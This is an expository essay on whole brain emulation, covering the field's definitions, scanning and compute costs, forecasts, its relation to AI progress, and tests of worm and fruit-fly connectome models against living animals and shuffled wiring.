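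*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea of emulating a brain into a research plan after a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's progress since then.

### What counts as an emulation

Both works distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so because its internal causes match the brain's at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state x, which changes by a rule f and produces an output by a rule g:

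x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t)), output = g(x(t)).

An emulation must use the same rule f as the original system, though it may store the state in a different form, while a simulation only has to match the output. The match cannot stay exact because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since the original brain might have behaved as the model does.

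Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would either remember the event or report having no memory of it.

The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum requirements for a model to count as a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons (95% in the web version, 90% in the full report), follow an accurate map of their synapses and distinguish between types of cell. Each simulated neuron must at least add up its inputs and fire, and the model must work at the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these requirements can still be inaccurate.

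The list does not include learning. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the project, argues that an emulation must also include hormones and other chemical influences, and synapses that change with experience. His longer list is more relevant to superhuman intelligence. A model with fixed synapses might behave normally for a few minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory, so it could hardly work through a problem that takes a week.

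### From a brain to a running program

First, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that lock its molecules in place. They then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so each point in the image must cover about 10 nanometres. No known method can collect this much detail from a living brain.

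In expansion microscopy, a newer way to scan, technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel swells until the tissue is about 20 times as wide. Light microscopes normally blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but in the swollen tissue they can show details as small as about 10 nanometres. A human brain expanded this much would fill about 11 cubic metres, so technicians would have to process it in pieces.

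Software then traces each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one, and people have to find and correct these errors.

The traced map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or with what effect. Electron microscopes produce grey images in which synapses with different receptors can look the same. Expanded tissue can take up coloured labels for particular proteins, which help to tell these synapses apart. Modellers use this information, along with recordings from living brains, to set the properties of each cell and synapse.

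The finished model also needs a body and surroundings, because a brain without input would not behave normally. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a detailed body would take about 100 trillion operations a second, and convincing surroundings several hundred trillion. Together these are less than a thousandth of what they think even a simple model of the brain would need. A new emulation might have to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

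### How much detail, and how much computing

Whole-brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: above some level of detail, the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on exactly what happens at lower levels. An engineer can emulate a computer without modelling the electrons in its chips because computers have this property. Turbulent water lacks it, since small eddies alter large ones. If the brain also lacks scale separation all the way down to single molecules, emulating it would be infeasible in practice.

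Sandberg and Bostrom set out 11 levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. The table lists six of them, with the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed. The last two columns show when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power, one if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and the other if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

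| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
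| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The computing required rises ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6, so even the majority view left the amount needed almost entirely uncertain.

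Computing prices have since followed the slower trend. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 billion would buy enough computing power for level 4 emulation in about 2008 on the supercomputer trend and in 2023 on the slower trend. Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first publicly ranked supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022.

Their figure for level 4 is also probably ten times too low. They assume 10¹⁵ synapses, each needing ten operations a thousand times a second, which comes to 10¹⁹ operations a second rather than 10¹⁸. The 2025 report's web version also gives about 10¹⁹ for a human brain, with 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory.

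Schons estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, the chips that run most artificial intelligence, and that a model of a human brain would need about 20,000. Such models spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating. Engineers can work on that problem, but nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs.

### Eighty-six billion simulated neurons

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 GPUs to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. According to Schons, it ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The chips were mostly waiting for messages from one another.

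Lacking a map of human synapses, the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, in which each point covers about a million times the volume of a cell. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. By the 2025 report's standard, the result is a simulation because its connections are largely guesses. It provides good evidence that computers can handle models of this size, but very little about whether a model with the right connections would think.

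Confident forecasts have also failed. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project's attempt to simulate a rodent brain, suggested in Scientific American in 2012 that digital brains might be able to represent the brain's inner workings by 2020. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 and ended in 2023 without a working human brain model. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges another common objection, that biologists have had a worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm.

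### Why data is the bottleneck

Schons says that modellers lack data. Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and modelling both on a computer. They conclude that the main problem for modelling is a shortage of recordings and maps, especially of both from the same animal.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's 300 neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain. Most large recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but usually too slowly to show each spike.

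Schons calculates that measuring every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The largest recordings today produce about 20 million, or 860,000 times fewer. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that this rate grows about fivefold per decade, which would close the gap in 85 years. The full report estimates a hundredfold increase since 2008, which would close it in about 50 years. Neither trend is likely to last that long, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the cells they pass.

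Even a complete recording of neural activity would leave it uncertain which neurons cause others to fire. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both. Researchers can tell the difference by switching on one neuron with light and watching how the others respond. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and so about 20 billion possible connections. Only about 0.01% of these pairs share a synapse, which leaves about two million to test. The same approach could not test every connection in a human brain, which has more than 100 trillion synapses.

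To avoid having to record activity across a whole human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's shape and molecules predict its behaviour, then applying those rules to a human brain mapped after death. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute warns that nobody could simulate a brain from its wiring diagram alone. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Ila Fiete, also at McGovern, sees promise in early studies that combine known wiring with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do.

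The proposal is reasonable, but its last step is a large one. Human neurons differ from rodent neurons in how much charge they leak and how easily they fire, so rules learned from a fish may need many corrections before they apply to humans.

The rules of learning are the hardest to obtain. Synapses change over hours and days, but methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can observe each piece only once. Small chemical changes can also affect learning greatly, as when lost sleep or some sedatives impair memory. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a permanently drugged person, and its makers might not notice in a short test.

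### The price of a map

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects in small animals cost about $100. At that price, a map of the human brain would cost

$100 × 86 billion = $8.6 trillion.

The real figure would be higher, because human neurons are larger and more branched than a fly's. Correcting the tracing of one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons puts the cost of these corrections alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that rate, correcting the tracings of all the neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output.

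A budget of $100 billion allows about $1.16 per neuron. The summary of the 2025 report projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. But the price halved roughly every five years between 1986 and 2024, and at that pace it would not reach $1 until the late 2050s. The 2030 date depends on machines taking over nearly all the checking.

The cost of tracing neurons may well fall. Google Research has released a tracing program called PATHFINDER, which cuts human checking about 80-fold, according to Schons. That would reduce the cost per mouse neuron from $1,000 to $12.50, or about $900 million for all 70 million neurons. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as different colours.

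These advances have changed the plans for mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for checking. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. The US National Institutes of Health has a more modest official plan, to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

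The largest pieces of brain tissue mapped so far are tiny. One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked only a small fraction of them. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, and that later ones would cost tens of billions. The multiplier is probably too small, because the cost of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain but about 1,200 times as many neurons.

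The images would also take up more than a billion terabytes at one byte per point. With points 10 nanometres apart, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them and a whole human brain about 1.35 × 10²¹. Compression could shrink the images about a hundredfold.

Imaging a human brain fast enough may be harder than storing the data. LICONN, an expansion microscopy method published in 2025, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about a million years to image a human brain. Other microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, 18,000 microscopes could image the brain in a year. This would be a huge project, but a rich country could conceivably undertake it.

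### Would a preserved brain keep its memories?

A map is useful for copying a particular person only if the preserved tissue still contains what that person knew. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists on whether it does. Invitations went to 305 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 4,125 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Of those the emails reached, 12% of the first group and 7% of the second responded. About three-quarters of the 312 respondents finished the survey.

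The survey asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at a very low temperature. This preserves the connections between neurons and should keep most large molecules in place, but it stops all brain activity.

| Question about the preserved brain | Median probability |
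|---|---|
| Could anyone, in theory, decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could an emulation reproduce the animal's memories, with recordings only from other animals? | 40% |
| Could it do so with earlier recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

The respondents disagreed in a way that the 41% figure does not reflect, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

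There is good evidence that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain falls electrically silent, and the patients still have their memories when they wake. This does not show which structures hold the memories. About 70% of respondents thought memories are held mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but they disagreed about how finely these would have to be read. The 2007 workshop had left much the same question open.

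People interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. One author also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. The survey is useful evidence that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, but it cannot show that they are right, since nobody has yet read a complex memory from a dead brain.

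### When might it happen?

| Source | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | – | 10 to 20 years before a human | Before 2050, if level 5 is enough |
| Survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024, median date for even odds | Worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or young zebrafish, 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |

The forecasts for human emulation differ by more than 75 years, partly because they describe different things. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and to have no particular person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom based their date mainly on computing power, which has turned out not to be the main obstacle.

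Schons calls his dates optimistic and says they depend on first emulating a small animal. He allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which extends his range to the end of the century. He budgets tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation but estimates that the first human map would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his budget depends on those prices falling.

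In the survey, the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but the median probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's memories, even with recordings from the same animal, was only 62%. The two medians may come from different people, but the mismatch suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about the dates. They also had to pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. The median respondent gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, well after Schons's main estimate.

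In May 2026 the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, also described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Anton Arkhipov, one of the institute's scientists, co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so the institute's estimate is not independent support for it.

### Could it arrive before advanced artificial intelligence?

One motive for emulation is to create powerful digital minds that start out with human values. Schons took up the subject largely for this reason, but the speed of AI development has made him less sure of it.

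By late 2026, AI systems not modelled on brains had advanced much further than any emulation. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervised an AI model that converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work.

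Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that emulation would therefore come too late to affect the transition to superhuman AI. They expect AI as capable as people in most fields within 20 years, and perhaps within five or ten. Even with that AI's help, they think a human emulation would take at least six more months, and probably more than a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, preparing the tissue takes weeks, and a careful team would test the whole process on a mouse first. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up every stage, because much of the work involves handling tissue.

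If Schons's dates are right, the argument is hard to reject. But it also implies that if very capable AI arrives soon, emulation might follow within a few years, much earlier than the survey's date of 2125. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 may have assumed that humans would keep doing the research at roughly the current pace.

A second objection is cost. At $2 an hour per GPU, 20,000 GPUs cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200. But those are present prices, and nobody expects emulation this decade. On Sandberg and Bostrom's slower trend, computing becomes ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, which would close a 200-fold gap in about 15 years. Competition from AI is a harder problem for emulation, because cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper to run, and designers can keep improving AI without preserving the way a human brain works.

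Emulation might still matter if governments agreed to pause AI development, which would give it time to catch up. Speeding up the work would then help only if the pause ended in the short interval between the earlier finishing date and the later one. Suppose emulation needs T months and extra funding saves a small number of months, Δ. If the pause has a constant chance of collapsing each month, the chance that it collapses in that interval is at most about

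Δ / (e × T),

where e is about 2.72. For a project that takes 12 months, finishing one month sooner would make the difference at most 3% of the time. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a promising project would persuade governments to extend the pause.

### The case that the research is harmful

Others who worry about AI argue that trying to build emulations could make matters worse. A complete emulation might be safe because it would think and care as a person does, but researchers would produce partial emulations first, such as an accurate model of how one part of the cortex learns. AI companies could copy the useful parts without the human values. On this view, the research does harm at every stage until it fully succeeds, and most projects never fully succeed.

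Filling gaps with machine learning would add to the danger. If a team does not know how a type of neuron changes over a day, it can train an artificial substitute until the whole model performs well. The result may be capable, but each substitution makes it less human and so undermines the reason for trusting it.

The argument is strongest for research into the brain's learning rules. People learn from far fewer examples than present AI systems do, so a company that discovered how they do it might gain a great deal. One start-up, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. Mapping the brain is less risky, because a wiring diagram of dead tissue does not show how the synapses change.

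The harm may be small, though, because AI has so far advanced very quickly while taking little from detailed neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and a field that small is unlikely to speed up AI by much. The risk would grow if emulation research received money on the scale that AI does now, and it would need that much to produce a human emulation by the 2040s.

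## Simulated brains checked against living animals

Researchers can build a model of a small animal's brain from its wiring and compare it with the original, but they cannot yet do this for humans. They have a wiring map, or connectome, for one species of worm and for the fruit fly. They can run a model built from the map, then check in living animals whether the same neurons respond and the same behaviour follows.

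### The worm

In 1986, biologists mapped the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well this map predicts the way signals spread. They used light to activate one neuron in the worm's head every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6% of those pairs, one neuron reliably affected the other.

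They then ran the same experiment in a model based on the wiring map. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but overall the model's predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair.

Wrong guesses about connection strengths explain only part of the mismatch. When Randi and colleagues gave every connection in the map whatever strength and sign best fitted the recordings, the match improved but remained poor. Neurons also send signals that bypass synapses by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor, sometimes within a second. Worms with a mutation that disrupts this release matched the wiring map somewhat better, but still poorly.

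The experiment may make the map look slightly worse than it is. The team had to hold the worms still, and their modified worms were less active than normal ones. The same pair of neurons also responded differently from one trial to the next, which no fixed map could predict.

Models with a narrower aim have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core set of neurons that control crawling. Left alone, this network settles into a state that favours forward movement, as other researchers had found. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm connects detailed neurons to a three-dimensional body. However, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that BAAIWorm covers one kind of behaviour and is not a complete digital worm.

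### A fly brain made of identical neurons

A much cruder model has done surprisingly well with the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a map of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses in a female's brain. Every neuron in their model follows the same equation, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

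dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron sends a spike and starts again from rest. The spike arrives at the next neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neuron's g by

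w = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts.

This input then fades over several milliseconds. It is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts which type a neuron is from how its synapses look under the electron microscope. By these equations, a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 spikes must arrive together to make a resting neuron fire.

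Real neurons differ in shape, threshold and timing, but the model leaves out these differences. Shiu and colleagues took every value except the 0.275 from earlier research. They chose the 0.275 so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it also depends on the wiring. MN9 responded in every run with the correct connection strengths, but in only one run out of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

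### Feeding and grooming

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, because most types didn't cause extension. Its detection of the types that did is better evidence, since it found 10 of the 14 with only one false positive.

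Some of the other predictions were riskier. Earlier research had suggested that taste neurons labelled Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but in the model they made MN9 fire less. When the team activated these neurons in real flies, fewer flies extended their proboscis to weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that activating bitter-sensing neurons would stop flies from responding even to strong sugar, while activating the Ir94e neurons would not.

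For grooming, the team stimulated the model's 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons. The model identified the four cell types that biologists had linked to antenna cleaning. It also predicted that one group of antennal neurons would strongly excite a key cell in this circuit and that another group would not, although the two groups have similar numbers of synapses with it (103 and 78). Recordings from flies confirmed both predictions.

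Altogether, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Without the 106 from the proboscis test, 84% agreed, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted constant. Most of the predictions are about which neurons take part in a response, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

Two of the errors have likely explanations. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding by shutting off an inhibitory neuron. It also missed another cell type, called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

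### Why the nerve cord matters

A fly's brain controls its legs through the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, but the map that Shiu and colleagues used ended at the neck. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord, joined by an intact neck. The map contains about 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a statement from MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the project. Bates, Phelps and colleagues had published a similar map of a female in June 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

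About 1,300 neurons carry signals down the fly's neck and about 1,800 carry signals up. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* found that the descending neurons seldom connect directly to motor neurons. Circuits in the nerve cord have to convert a signal to turn left, for example, into movements of six legs. Bates and colleagues calculated that the main influence on motor neurons comes from sensors in the same part of the body, so much of the control is local. The builders of a model that includes only the brain have to invent the circuits that turn its commands into movement.

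Even these maps have large gaps. In the 2025 preprint of the male study, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues could identify both the sending and the receiving neuron for only about 40% of synaptic connections. For the female, the figure is 18%. If the gaps are spread evenly, most strong connections still appear on the map, but with too few synapses.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

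Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes eventually to copy human brains, had already connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. On 8 March 2026 its co-founder Michael Andregg announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In the company's video, the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains how the video was made. The brain is the 2024 model, and Shiu now works for Eon. Events in the virtual world stimulate the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and its output moves the body for the next 15. Eon reads this output from only a few descending neurons, such as two that steer and one that sets forward speed. MN9 controls feeding. Controllers trained to imitate real flies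 then move the 87-joint body.

Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The simulated fly also has a model visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

The wiring therefore influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, while the trained controllers generated its walking movements. The walking is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches a fly's movements without copying a fly's nerve cord.

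Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the share of the 164 predictions from 2024 that held, but those came from a model without a body. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy score for the embodied fly. A launch text quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives 95% for the earlier model, probably based on its 101 correct answers out of 106 in the proboscis test. Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

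Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar fly body walk using the connectome of a worm. They connected the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The body walked convincingly, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who helped to build the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body as Eon's was might produce a walking fly. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

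Brunton's result means that lifelike walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. It casts less doubt on the choice of behaviour, since Eon used neurons that biologists already associate with turning, grooming and feeding. The obvious check would be to run the same body with a shuffled brain, but Eon's account does not describe such a test.

### Flies that play video games

Within days of the male map's release, programmers had connected it to video games. Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom stimulates the model's sensory neurons with each frame and converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons to try to teach the simulated fly to avoid damage. Jessica Paquette did something similar with Super Mario 64. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a clip in which Mario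 repeatedly flies into a wall.

Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), he concluded that most of them do not show the connectome turning what it senses into action. Some programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome. Such a controller can learn to pick useful patterns out of almost any sufficiently varied activity, as Brunton's worm had shown. Others adjusted the connectome model itself until it played well. In both cases the skill comes mainly from the training.

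The simulated fly in the rhythm game Beat Saber was an extreme case. It made little use of what was on the screen, and its creator said it was overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others. The demonstrations showed that amateurs can now run a model of an entire fly nervous system, but few tested whether the fly's wiring suits a game better than another network of the same size.

### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

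In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a much better test, described in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They applied Shiu's equation and constants to the female map and put the network, without any training, in a simulated body. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and another turned the activity of motor and steering neurons into steps. In arenas with walls, the simulated fly found 95% of 32 odour sources. It found 18% when the team shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off.

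The researchers invented the rule for moving the legs, and it wrongly turned the model away from the side with stronger activity, while a real fly turns towards it. But the real and the shuffled network used the same rule, so the difference between 95% and 18% must come from the wiring. This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can produce useful behaviour without training.

Before using the body, Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down in advance what would count as a pass. Seven passed, including the suppression of feeding by bitter taste, which they had expected to fail.

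*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, November 2026) tested both the male and the female fly connectome in simulated bodies that could walk and fly. The wiring produced reflexes, rhythms and command signals. For instance, when a leg joint was pushed, it pushed back in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors. However, the wiring did not coordinate these outputs into behaviour, so Muñoz Arias had to add engineered parts that the connectome could control.

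Fly wiring can also help a network learn tasks that no fly performs. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the male fly's connections but trained their strengths, first for adding numbers and then for matching scenes with descriptions. The network did better at both tasks than shuffled versions of itself.

| Test | Connection strengths | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
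|---|---|---|---|
| MN9 responds to sugar (Shiu and colleagues) | From synapse counts | 100% | 1% |
| Odour sources found (Minnick and colleagues) | From synapse counts | 95% | 18% |
| Addition (Cho and colleagues) | Trained | 93% | 68% |
| Matching scenes and descriptions (Cho and colleagues) | Trained | 62% | 44% |

With training, even a shuffled network gets most of the additions right, so success at a trained task is weak evidence about the wiring. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a smaller study, done earlier by Yad, of the 434 neurons in a fly's internal compass. After training, the real wiring held a direction more accurately than 24 of 30 networks with the same number of connections per neuron, which could easily be chance. In a version of the task that involved keeping track of turns, all 30 did better than the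 real wiring.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The computational neuroscientist Jakob Macke told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome "tells you how information could flow from A to B", but not which route the animal uses. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to the strength of connections, and a constant that suits one map may not suit another. In Shiu's model, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second strongly activated MN9. Minnick and colleagues used the same constants with the female map and got no response at that rate, and fewer than two spikes a second when they doubled it. The gaps in the female map may be the cause.

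The map omits some connections. A fly escapes danger when a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers its jumping muscles. This signal failed in the model because in real flies it passes mainly through an electrical synapse, a direct channel between two cells, which the map does not include. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute by hand, the signal got through.

Their model also simulated the response to smells poorly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the neurons in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. In the model it activated 68%, and different odours activated nearly the same ones. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength brought the figure close to normal. The team knew what to correct because biologists had already measured this activity in real flies. Nobody has comparable measurements for most circuits in a human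 brain.

Even with the same wiring, a fly's behaviour also depends on whether it is hungry, aroused or ready to mate, and on what it has learned. The synapses in Eon's simulated fly never change. The wiring data included a circuit for learning about odours but no learning rule, so Minnick and colleagues added one by which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. The simulated fly then began to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

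Researchers may be able to fill these gaps. Janne Lappalainen, Macke, Turaga and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained its unknown properties until it could detect motion. Its neurons then responded much like those of real flies, though the team had not trained it on recordings of real neurons. This method works when researchers know what a circuit is for. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Ila Fiete says the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

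### From a fly to a cortex

Flies are an unusually favourable case for brain simulation. Their brains are so alike that Berg and colleagues could match 97.5% of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier maps. Genes set much of the wiring, and its layout often shows a circuit's function, as in the fly's compass, whose neurons form a ring. Mineault contrasts this with the mammalian cortex, where learning shapes much of what a circuit does. Two people who speak different languages have broadly similar brain regions, so the difference must lie in fine connections and their strengths, which present models guess.

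The cortex is also full of loops, which magnify errors. If a circuit feeds 90% of its activity back into itself each time round, an input grows to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times its original size. If the model's synapses are 5% too strong, the input grows to 18 times its original size, and if they are 12% too strong, the activity never dies down. Something like this happened in Minnick's odour circuit, which stayed active after the smell had gone. Errors affect the sugar response less because it needs only a short chain of neurons.

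Real brains adjust the strengths of their synapses to keep activity within bounds. A model could prevent runaway activity in the same way, but this would not restore the particular strengths that may store a person's knowledge.

### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body, responses to controlled interference, and activity that the modellers have not seen. The 2026 experiments suggest that modellers should also fix their predictions in advance and compare the real wiring with shuffled wiring, using the same untrained link to the body for both.

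A fair target is for the model to predict an animal's responses as well as the responses of another animal of the same species do. For the worm, that would mean repeating Randi's experiment in the model and getting most of the responses right. A similar test may soon be possible in a vertebrate. Januszewski and Jain report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the brain activity and the wiring of a single young zebrafish. Modellers could fit their model's unknown values to part of the recording, then try to predict the rest.

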